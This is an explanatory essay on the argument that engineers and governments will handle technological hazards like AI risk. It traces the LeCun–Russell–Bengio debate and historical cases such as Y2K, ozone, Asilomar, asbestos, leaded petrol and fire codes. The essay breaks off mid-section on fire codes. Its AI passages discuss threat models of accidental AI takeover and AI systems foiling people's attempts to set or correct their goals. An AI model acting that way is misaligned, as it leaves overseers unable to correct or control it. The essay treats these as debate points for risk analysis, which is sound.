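# The "someone will handle it" argument against prioritising a technological risk

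## What does the "someone will handle it" argument claim?

The "someone will handle it" argument (the "handling argument" for short) is a common reason for giving a technological hazard little attention before it has done serious harm. People who make it expect engineers, companies and governments to deal with the hazard when it appears, and conclude that anyone with time or money to spare today should spend it on some other problem. The argument could apply to any technology, but much of the recent debate is about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the people who build AI have made the argument in public, and colleagues of equal standing have disputed it.

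One such dispute took place on Facebook in October 2019, and a forum post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had shared an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador against the fear of an accidental AI takeover. In the comments, Yoshua Bengio, who shares a Turing Award with LeCun, accepted that AI systems might one day foil our attempts to give them harmless goals, so he wanted more research on how machines could learn moral values, and maybe on public policy. LeCun answered that people able to build such systems could also build equally powerful ones to set the goals. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design, he added, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." Bengio still thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues."

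LeCun had made the same point a little earlier, in reply to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

### The five steps

Spelled out, the reply has five steps:

1. People will notice the hazard in time to act.
2. Capable people will then want to fix it.
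3. They will succeed.
4. Extra effort before that point would add little.
5. So other problems should come first.

All of these claims appear in the thread. LeCun expected mistakes, like those in the early jetliners that lost wings, and wanted a way to change a machine's objective quickly "when issues surface", which assumes that people will notice the issues. The remark about brakes concerns motive. As for success, LeCun thought machines would be "much, much easier" to control than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's goals directly, while schooling and law can only nudge a person's. The remark about angels makes early work sound pointless. Zador drew the conclusion about priority, calling talk of killer robots "a distraction from much more serious issues."

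LeCun and Russell disagreed most sharply about Facebook, although they accepted the same facts. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as people correcting a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, which was the kind of mistake LeCun thought only very stupid people would make. Both descriptions are accurate, because Facebook did correct the mistake, but only after it had operated on an enormous scale.

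Facebook's error was a survivable failure, meaning an accident small enough that people can learn from it and correct the design. The lost wings killed passengers, but they were survivable in the same sense for everyone else. The handling argument depends heavily on such failures, because they are how engineers usually find out what they got wrong. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why isn't the threat clear once the problems are discovered?* doubts that AI willản produce them. The commenter argues that only an accident on the scale of Chernobyl would shock AI researchers into changing their habits, and that a system capable of causing one may be only slightly less capable than one that could cause a global catastrophe. The size of that gap is a guess, but LeCun's comparison with jetliners is reassuring only to someone who thinks the gap is wide.

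The "someone" varies between versions of the argument. In December 2024 the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether "the government, or somebody" would work out how to avoid the threat from superintelligent AI. Altman had faith in researchers, as Allison Morrow (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not...*. But Altman thought that even if the technical problems were solved, governments would need to coordinate, which "seems challenging". Morrow countered that policymaking tends to go "slowly, inefficiently and often not at all." Altman's version therefore depends on both researchers and governments, and solving the technical problems would not guarantee that governments coordinate.

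In the version of the argument given by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, the "someone" is humanity as a whole. Pichai said in 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, that if the chance of catastrophe is really high, everyone will at some point line up to prevent it, so the danger has a "self-modulating aspect". On this account, people's motive to act grows with the threat, and the argument depends almost entirely on their seeing the danger while there is still time to prevent it. But in the same answer Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and said people must work "very, very hard" to make the technology turn out well.

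### A forecast and a priority

The argument contains a forecast that people will notice the problem, want to fix it and succeed. It also contains a judgement of priority, that early effort adds little and other problems should come first. One can consistently accept the forecast and reject the judgement.

Bengio suspected that part of the 2019 quarrel was of this sort. Perhaps, Bengio wrote, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can solve value alignment (getting a machine's goals to match what humans want), while Russell was not satisfied with running such a risk when humanity's existence was at stake. The number was only Bengio's way of making the point, but it is worth taking literally for a moment. If failure meant the death of everyone, one chance in a thousand, spread over some eight billion people, comes to an average of eight million deaths. No regulator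 would license a dam on those terms. (Bengio's own mood has swung since. Fortune (2026) describes a period in which Bengio felt "desperate", followed by a striking turn to optimism.)

The eight million expected deaths measure the danger that remains, but a person choosing what to work on also needs to know how much the work would reduce it. Three terms make this easier to discuss. The default response is what engineers, firms and governments would do about a hazard without the extra effort under discussion. The residual risk is the chance that the default response fails. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of effort, given what others will do anyway.

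Suppose the default response to some hazard would work 95 times in 100, and a research programme begun ten years early would raise that to 96. The residual risk is 5%, and the programme takes one percentage point off it. Write r for the residual risk, r′ for the risk that remains once the programme has done its work, H for the harm if things go wrong and C for the cost. What one should compare across problems is then

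(r − r′) × H / C.

The reassuring 95% figure enters this formula only through r. A small r limits how much good the programme can do, but it doesn't determine how much it will do. A 1% risk may deserve a lot of research money if a cheap programme could halve it and H is large enough, while a 5% risk that nobody can reduce deserves none.

How much priority a risk deserves also depends on its neglectedness, meaning how little effort it receives compared with what it could usefully absorb. The first researchers in an empty field can usually find easier and more useful things to do than the ten-thousandth. In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel judged the published arguments for working on AI risk to be indecisive but was still fairly optimistic about the work, partly because fewer than a hundred people in the world were then doing it with the very long term in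 mind. That count is now out of date, and a commenter on the forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* denies that AI risk is neglected. Even if the risk is neglected today, that doesn't refute the forecast that someone will handle it, because people who make this argument expect most of the effort to come later.

Many people who accept a hopeful forecast but keep working on the risk are longtermists, meaning that they give great weight to the far future and therefore to anything that could cut it off. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance that AI turns out safe without extra effort from longtermists at about 90%, and he still works on AI safety. But longtermism does not automatically make a hazard a priority. Garfinkel pointed out that leverage is what matters to a longtermist, meaning the chance to influence an outcome that could go either way and would last. An Englishman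 in 1780 who foresaw the whole industrial revolution might still have found nothing to do that would foreseeably improve the world today. So someone can think a technology is momentous, distrust the people in charge of it, and still have a good reason to work on something else.

A favourable forecast can also change what kind of work is worth doing without changing how much should be done. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett expects substantial regulation of AI by default. He urges those who had meant to campaign for regulation to help make it thoughtful and well targeted, rather than telling them to "sit back and relax".

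### The version of 2013

Luke Muehlhauser gave the fullest early statement of the forecast in 2013, though he did not believe it. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He asked whether the world's leading decision-makers, whom he called "elites", could manage the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. He then set out a case for hope and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

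The argument is that if signs of human-level AI appear beforehand, elites will probably take precautions, as they did over asteroids and as they do, at great expense, over climate change. Self-interest should also motivate them, since nobody wants to die in an AI disaster, whereas the people who cause climate change are often not the ones it harms. The signs will probably appear, because new ideas in computing usually take years of work to produce results, performance in fields such as speech recognition and robotics mostly improves smoothly, and each announcement that a machine has matched humans at some task draws attention. The precautions should be enough, because leaders can find good experts by crude methods such as looking for Nobel prize winners, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and countries can overcome arms races.

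Muehlhauser presented all this for the sake of argument and said that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser himself had doubts. He thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, as in the 2008 financial crisis. He also estimated a greater than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI, and thought the eventual safety measures would probably be insufficient.

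The argument was also not deductively valid, as Muehlhauser conceded, because several things that are each likely need not be likely together. If there is a 90% chance that the signals appear, a 90% chance that people take precautions if the signals appear, and a 90% chance that the precautions succeed, the chance of all three is only about 73%. The overall chance of success is at least that high, because the world might also cope without any warning.

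Muehlhauser's follow-up, *Elites and AI*, answered the original question "probably not" and included a collection of other people's opinions. Muehlhauser warned that the sample represented no particular group, but it does show which steps of the argument people reject. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected the risk to be noticed too late, with a "last-minute scramble" to slow research down. The economist James Miller worried about motive. In Miller's example, the United States and China both know that haste could produce a machine that destroys the world. Yet each is tempted to hurry if the other goes slowly, because the winner would control everything, and each is tempted to hurry if the other hurries, because losing would be intolerable. Both therefore speed up, even though both would like to be rid of the danger.

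The optimists in the collection answered the same points. Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, observed that somebody would have profited from a German atomic bomb, whereas nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, a former charity researcher, noted that the world had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used two, and added that people can want to prevent a catastrophe in the present without caring about the far future at all. Paul Christiano, who works on the control of AI systems, expected engineers to have dealt with slightly easier versions of each control problem before they met the hard one. If he is right, survivable failures will come first. He still listed, in the same document, what could go wrong and what people might do about it.

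### Arguments that resemble it

People seldom make the handling argument on its own. In a half-joking 2016 post, LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said that any such risk was decades away. He then added a handling argument, that it would take "many stupid engineering mistakes" to cause one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, agreed about the timing and remarked that LeCun seemed to think he was disagreeing with someone.

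The "someone will handle it" argument is most likely to be confused with the view that the hazard is unreal. LeCun and Zador took that view when they wrote that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that many people find a superintelligent machine going rogue implausible and mistakenly dismiss the wider danger along with it. Someone who makes the handling argument accepts that the hazard would be serious if nobody acted, just as cars without brakes kill people. A critic who proves that the hazard is real has therefore refuted only the view that it is unreal. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun has "no question" that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but he is confident in the engineering. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of his views, describes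 future systems as having built-in guardrails and being about as risky as aircraft.

A second related belief is that nothing can be done. It leads to the same advice for a different reason, that early effort would be futile rather than unnecessary. Nobody can consistently hold both views about the same hazard, though people do switch between them in conversation. *Loss of control*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sensibly lists them as separate objections. One is that developers might solve the problems "by default anyway" while trying to make AI useful, and another is that the problem might be extremely difficult. The economist Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* makes a version of a further argument, that early work might fail simply because it is early.

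The "someone will handle it" argument differs from the claim that the hazard is too improbable to matter. *The basic argument for AI safety* disputes that second claim, arguing that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology we could not be confident of surviving is a credible risk that deserves urgent investigation. That dispute is about how probable a hazard must be before it deserves attention. The handling argument does not depend on such a threshold, and it can apply to hazards that would be close to certain if everyone ignored them. For example, a car with no brakes will eventually crash, but few car buyers worry about this because they expect manufacturers to fit brakes.

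Each step of the argument needs different evidence. The record of past warnings and the history of fire codes bear on whether people notice a hazard and act in time. How engineers already work, and what AI developers and governments have done since the optimists made their predictions, should indicate whether capable people pursue safety without special prompting. People inside and outside a technology both forecast success, so it helps to know which group judges risks better. The claim that early effort adds little depends on how much advance study is worth when others will probably handle the hazard anyway, and on whether starting now is better than starting later. The advice to put other problems first can also be tested by considering what happens when everyone follows it.

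## How often have hazards that people warned about been handled?

People who expect somebody to deal with a new hazard often point out that many predicted disasters never came. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argues that when forecasting, we often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. He calls this mistake sleepwalk bias because we picture people sleepwalking into the disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, various forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the year 2000 computer bug.

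Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it. The other is that people blur predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. If a listener takes a warning for a prediction, it will sound too gloomy, because somebody usually does act. (Some speakers may blur the two on purpose, since a flat prediction of doom gets more attention.)

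One of Schubert's readers quoted a much stronger version in the comments, from the *Dilbert* cartoonist Scott Adams. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" holds that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it." His evidence was that the world had not run out of food or oil, fought a nuclear war, or seen debt destroy the American economy. Other readers objected that Malthus said food would run out if population grew without limit, which it hasn't done. They also argued that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, to nearly everyone's surprise, rather than through any plan. One reader wondered how many of Adams's disasters had ever been coming.

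Another reader gave examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union with Britain still undefeated, although many German generals had resolved never again to fight on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders felt free to be reckless because they thought the monetary authorities had tamed the business cycle. This last example is the most difficult for the "someone will handle it" argument, because the traders were relying on a version of it.

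These examples sink Adams's law, which allows no exceptions. They do less damage to Schubert, who replied that people do sleepwalk into disasters, only less often than we expect. He offered the bias as one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh. He also listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it.
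3. They can observe it, but it isn't vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns.
4. Conflicts, or the temptation to leave the work to others, stand in the way.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guesses that people predict roughly the same amount of sleepwalking for every hazard, when the real amount varies a great deal. If so, a general tendency to cope is weak evidence about how a particular technology will be handled, and it makes more sense to look at what happened in particular cases.

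### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 bug (Y2K) began with an assumption that it would be handled. Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers recorded years with two digits, and a computer might later take 00 to mean 1900. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that programmers expected the problem to go away as owners replaced their machines and software. Owners did replace the machines, but many kept the old date format. In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, the software researcher Capers Jones recalls that people at IBM knew about the problem "pretty early", but that he gave it little attention until the 1990s.

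Governments were also late to act on Y2K. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study in 1996, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, with less than two years to go. Heavy spending followed. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), puts American spending at about $100 billion, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. When the date came, the worst problems were some late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, a spy satellite system that worked poorly for a while, and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

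The economist John Quiggin thinks that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. According to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005), Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems, inadequately in the eyes of most campaigners. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy was fine, as were small businesses and schools that had done nothing, even in countries that had spent heavily. Quiggin also thinks that people could have known better by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had said that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But no critical system failed in 1999, so the same reasoning implied that none would fail in 2000. Quiggin thinks that most organisations should have waited for things to break and then fixed them.

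Defenders of the spending dispute the example of Italy. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that big Italian and Spanish companies did not ignore the bug, even if their governments said little about it, and that countries which started early helped those which started late. The Senate committee added that latecomers made far more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, partly by turning computer clocks back. Some places did have trouble. *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column from January 2000, mentions major problems in The Gambia.

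Quiggin finds borrowed expertise hard to reconcile with the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. If borrowing worked, he asks, why didn't Australia do it? One reply is that somebody had to go first. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Quiggin accepts that a few systems had to run without interruption and needed repair beforehand, and his critics are mostly talking about large organisations. Most likely, the default response worked, but people spent far more on it than they needed to.

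Studying the Y2K bug earlier would have helped mainly by saving money. The most frightening forecasts concerned "embedded" chips, which are built into lifts, power stations and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, so the earlier estimate was two to three thousand times too high. Similar tests in 1995 could have saved a great deal of money. Quiggin notes that by the time politicians took an interest, it was already too late for a cheap and complete repair.

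The conditions for handling Y2K were also about as favourable as they could be, and almost none of Schubert's five conditions held. Everyone knew the date, the fault was simple, and a company that fixed its own computers protected itself whatever its rivals did.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion was a harder test. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. CFCs are stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects living things from ultraviolet light, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early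 warnings* also dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, though it says scientists may have missed earlier clues.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science linking CFCs to damage to the ozone layer, and other uses kept growing. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. They later tightened it into a phase-out, and every country has now ratified the protocol. The United Nations' scientific panel expects the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

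The main remedy came thirteen years after the warning, and by then a hole had opened in the ozone layer. It was still a remarkable success, because the gas was invisible, the harm lay mostly in the future, and every country had a reason to let the others go first. Early study was essential because it gave chemists a possible explanation for the Antarctic hole, which nobody had predicted. They already knew from work in the 1970s what chlorine does to ozone, and within about two years of the hole's discovery they had strong evidence that chlorine was to blame.

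Luck also played a part. The chemical industry had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that the industry could have built its products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought a catastrophic hole might then have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

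### Asilomar and Szilárd

Biologists responded much faster to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Grace (2015) reconstructs the story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 1971 Bob Pollack, a fellow scientist, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and put the result into living bacteria. Pollack objected to the second step. The laboratory combined the DNA in 1972, but Berg called off putting it into bacteria. In 1973 a new method made such experiments easy for almost any laboratory, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on some of them. Everybody complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and wrote safety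 rules, which the main American funding agency then adopted. Companies followed the rules too, although they didn't have to.

Rules were in place less than four years after the first objection, and nobody had come to harm. The researchers themselves noticed a danger, wanted to prevent it and acted without waiting for a law. But the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, and Grace says that modern scientists disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this at the time. The episode therefore supports only part of the handling argument. It is good evidence that experts can notice a possible hazard and be willing to act, but much weaker evidence that they would have succeeded if the danger had been real.

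Grace thinks the rules would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real. But one of the main safeguards, a strain of *E. coli* bred to die outside the laboratory, was hardier than its makers believed. Grace also gives an example of how little a partial safeguard can be worth. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. This halves the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, the procedures only delay that by about a month.

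Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with those already possible. Bioethicists had been discussing genetic engineering for some time, which helped make scientists receptive, and a smaller meeting on tumour viruses had taken place at Asilomar about a year and a half before. But nobody seems to have done earlier research aimed at the risks of recombinant DNA. Someone making the handling argument can fairly cite Asilomar as a case where people organised a large response almost from scratch.

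Grace's companion study is about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who did look far ahead. He saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any that existed. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. It isn't clear whether he meant the patent to keep the idea hidden or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings. Szilárd had more luck persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several governments to start work on a bomb. These efforts probably slowed the German project a little, but it was far behind for other reasons. The warning that Szilárd and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, which does not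 seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb.

Szilárd was right very early but changed rather little. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for comparable cases, in which people had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without much support from other scientists, experience of similar problems or any way to tell whether their efforts were working. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of ten. None was a clear example. Szilárd, whom the research group included for comparison, scored highest with 7.2, and Asilomar and Y2K both scored just under six.

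AI Impacts spent only half an hour on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and it calls its ratings highly uncertain. Still, the result makes it harder to argue from history in either direction. If hardly anyone has worked on a hazard decades in advance, there are few successes or failures of such work to cite. The survey also found, in the optimists' favour, that people could usually learn as they went, even where the researcher had expected that they couldn't. Americans preparing for Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to learn from, and the Swiss, who planned a mountain fortress against invasion, could watch other countries fight. AI Impacts suggests that either such feedback is common, in which case people may well get it with AI too, or AI is an unusual case.

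### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors reported that the dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931. By 1960 researchers had tied asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999, 101 years after the first warning, and Russia still mines it. Mesothelioma often takes thirty or forty years to appear, so thousands of British people still die every year from asbestos they breathed in decades ago.

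The danger from leaded petrol took decades to address. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several public health experts objected as soon as the fuel went on sale. In 1924 workers at plants that made the additive went mad and died. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, and sales stopped for a time. A committee of experts then found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. The government left most of that study to the industry, whose scientists dominated the subject for the next forty years.

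Their hold broke partly by accident. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was using lead to measure the age of the Earth, kept finding contamination in his samples, and in 1965 he published evidence that people carried far more lead than was natural. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to control other pollutants. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By then several generations of children had breathed in enough lead to harm their brains. AI Impacts gave Patterson one of its lowest scores, 3.7, because he was reacting to a problem that already existed. The score is fair, although Patterson was still ahead of nearly everybody else, even about forty years after the first warnings.

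Adams's law fits asbestos and lead poorly. Both disasters moved very slowly, and the slowness made them worse. A worker who breathed the dust in 1930 might not fall ill until 1965, by which time the manager responsible had probably retired. Slow change gives people time to act only if they can see it happening, and in Schubert's terms both hazards were hard to observe and easy to put off. The European Environment Agency says that in such cases the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly assigned to someone, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more spread out and further off.

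The lead and ozone cases are also a problem for anyone who puts much faith in early research. People studied both hazards early enough. With lead, the authorities chose further study instead of acting, and let the sellers pay for it. Knowledge about ozone mattered because governments eventually took control of it from the manufacturers and based a treaty on it.

### How many warnings were false?

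In 2001, the European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which covers 14 cases, including asbestos and CFCs. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. It included CFCs because it thought people could have acted sooner even in that case. A second volume followed in 2013. According to PreventionWeb's summary, some companies hid or ignored evidence of danger and some scientists played it down, at times under pressure from vested interests, but five of the new cases show the benefits of a quick response.

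The first volume consists entirely of warnings that people failed to heed, so the two volumes together give the impression that people nearly always act too late. The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases for their chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

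They searched the literature on health and the environment for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of authors. They then checked each case against the science, looking first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, then to journals. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had given scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

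Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that didn't return.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that regulators wrongly believed could cause cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to let producers irradiate food, which kills germs.
- In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

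The response to swine flu did the most damage. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one had died. Officials reasoned that every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic, so the government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee barely discussed the idea.

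About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, which several authors had dismissed as a scare, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. For another third, including mobile phones, Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was too unsettled to judge. Most of the others were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings.

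The review's method can't support a claim that strong. Four of 88 accusations of overreaction passed a strict test, but that doesn't measure the share of all warnings that are false. The test is also biased against finding false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents into refusing it, but it doesn't count because health agencies rightly ignored it. Every unsettled case counts against the people who called it a false alarm, though some of them may yet turn out to be right. The review does undermine the belief that famous scares nearly always come to nothing.

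### Why nobody has a success rate

Nobody knows what share of technological hazards people handle when they are warned in advance, and collecting more case studies wouldn't fix that.

Authors pick cases because the cases are famous or fit the argument. Schubert looked for predicted disasters that people had averted, the European Environment Agency looked for warnings that people had ignored, and both found many. A commenter on *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* proposed avoiding this problem by choosing a field in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, or perhaps the first hundred results of a database search. The closest study to this may be *True Warnings and False Alarms*, in which the sociologist Allan Mazur used decades of hindsight to judge 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from DDT to contraceptive pills. But Mazur wanted to know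 which early signs distinguish a sound warning from a bad one, not whether anyone dealt with the sound ones in time.

Even a fair sample would contain cases that nobody could classify. When a warning is followed by no disaster, people may have averted the disaster completely, or the warning may have been a false alarm. Y2K is one such case. As Quiggin points out, those who wanted to repair everything did not risk embarrassment, because they could credit the repairs if the New Year was quiet. A careful comparison of countries and firms that had spent different amounts was the obvious way to settle the matter, but governments never paid for one, although they had every reason to want the answer. Slate suggests that this was probably because they were a little embarrassed.

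The success rate also depends on what "handled" means. Leaded petrol has been handled in the sense that no country still sells it for cars, but that came too late for the people it poisoned in 1924. If a hazard counts as handled once rich countries have brought it largely under control, all five technological hazards above qualify, leaving out Szilárd's bomb. If people must have acted before the hazard did widespread harm, only Y2K, ozone and recombinant DNA qualify, and ozone is debatable because of the hole. If the danger must also have been real, recombinant DNA drops out and Y2K is disputed. Depending on the definition, the success rate for these five hazards ranges from 100% down to 20% or less.

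For most technologies the generous standard is reasonable. Societies survived asbestos and lead and learned to test chemicals more carefully, although only after a great many people had died. But the standard assumes that society can survive the failure, so it offers no reassurance about a hazard whose first serious accident might leave no second chance. City fires are a long series of similar accidents, with records of what people changed after each one, so they at least show how quickly people learn when they do get another chance.

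## What does the history of fire codes show?

For most of history, large parts of cities regularly burned down. Houses were wooden and close together, and people used open flames for cooking, heating and light. Jason Crawford's *No silver bullet*, published by The Roots of Progress, lists some of the best-known fires, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923, including four in Boston and three each in London and New York. By the early 1900s, richer countries had mostly stopped fires from spreading over many blocks, and people on both sides of the AI debate now cite this success.

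### How cities stopped burning

Crawford's main point is that controlling fires took more than one invention. Firefighters had used hand pumps since antiquity, but steam engines could throw far more water, and higher. The fire hose, invented in the late 1600s, let crews get close to the base of a fire instead of spraying the building from outside. Powerful pumps then needed more water than a bucket brigade could bring, so cities installed hydrants. The hydrants often supplied too little water because engineers had designed the pipes for daily household use, so cities had to enlarge the supply.

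The brigades also had to improve. Many early firefighters were rowdy young volunteers with no training, and at least one story describes two rival teams having a fist fight at a fire. In the 19th century, cities organised them into professional departments, almost like armies. The telegraph and telephone brought crews sooner, and automatic sprinklers later detected fires and sprayed water on them at once. Cities also rebuilt in brick, stone and concrete, under building codes that specified, for example, how thick walls had to be and which tests materials had to pass.

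Electric light replaced many open flames, but early wiring was so shoddy that it increased the risk of fire. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the installations at the Chicago World's Fair, which had no major electrical fire. He then opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says that he had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional groups of fire insurers. He ran his first test on 24 March 1894, and the laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

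UL is the closest example in this history of advance study, or work on a hazard before it has caused serious harm or taken its final technical form. Merrill started after the first electrical fires, but early enough to influence how manufacturers built electrical equipment. Insurers had a good reason to help him because they would otherwise have to pay for the fires.

### The hoses at Baltimore

Insurers had less success standardising hose connections. Each manufacturer patented its own hydrant design, including the screw thread that joined hydrant to hose, and the differences protected it from competitors, so one city's engines often couldn't use another's hydrants (Seck and Evans, 2004, *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*). The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, traced the problem back to at least the Boston fire of 1872. Fire insurers and the National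 Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire standards, called for a single national thread but got little support.

On 7 February 1904 a fire started in the business district of Baltimore. Engines came by train from Washington within a few hours, but their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. More crews followed from Philadelphia, New York and elsewhere, and only some of their hoses fitted. According to Fire Engineering's *Baltimore 1904*, crews who could not connect pumped water from barrels and natural waterways instead. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings over seventy blocks, but killed only one person, a firefighter.

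Later that year a small fire broke out at the National Bureau of Standards, and an employee found that the hoses from its north and south buildings would not connect. One of his colleagues had already counted about 600 kinds of hose coupling across the country.

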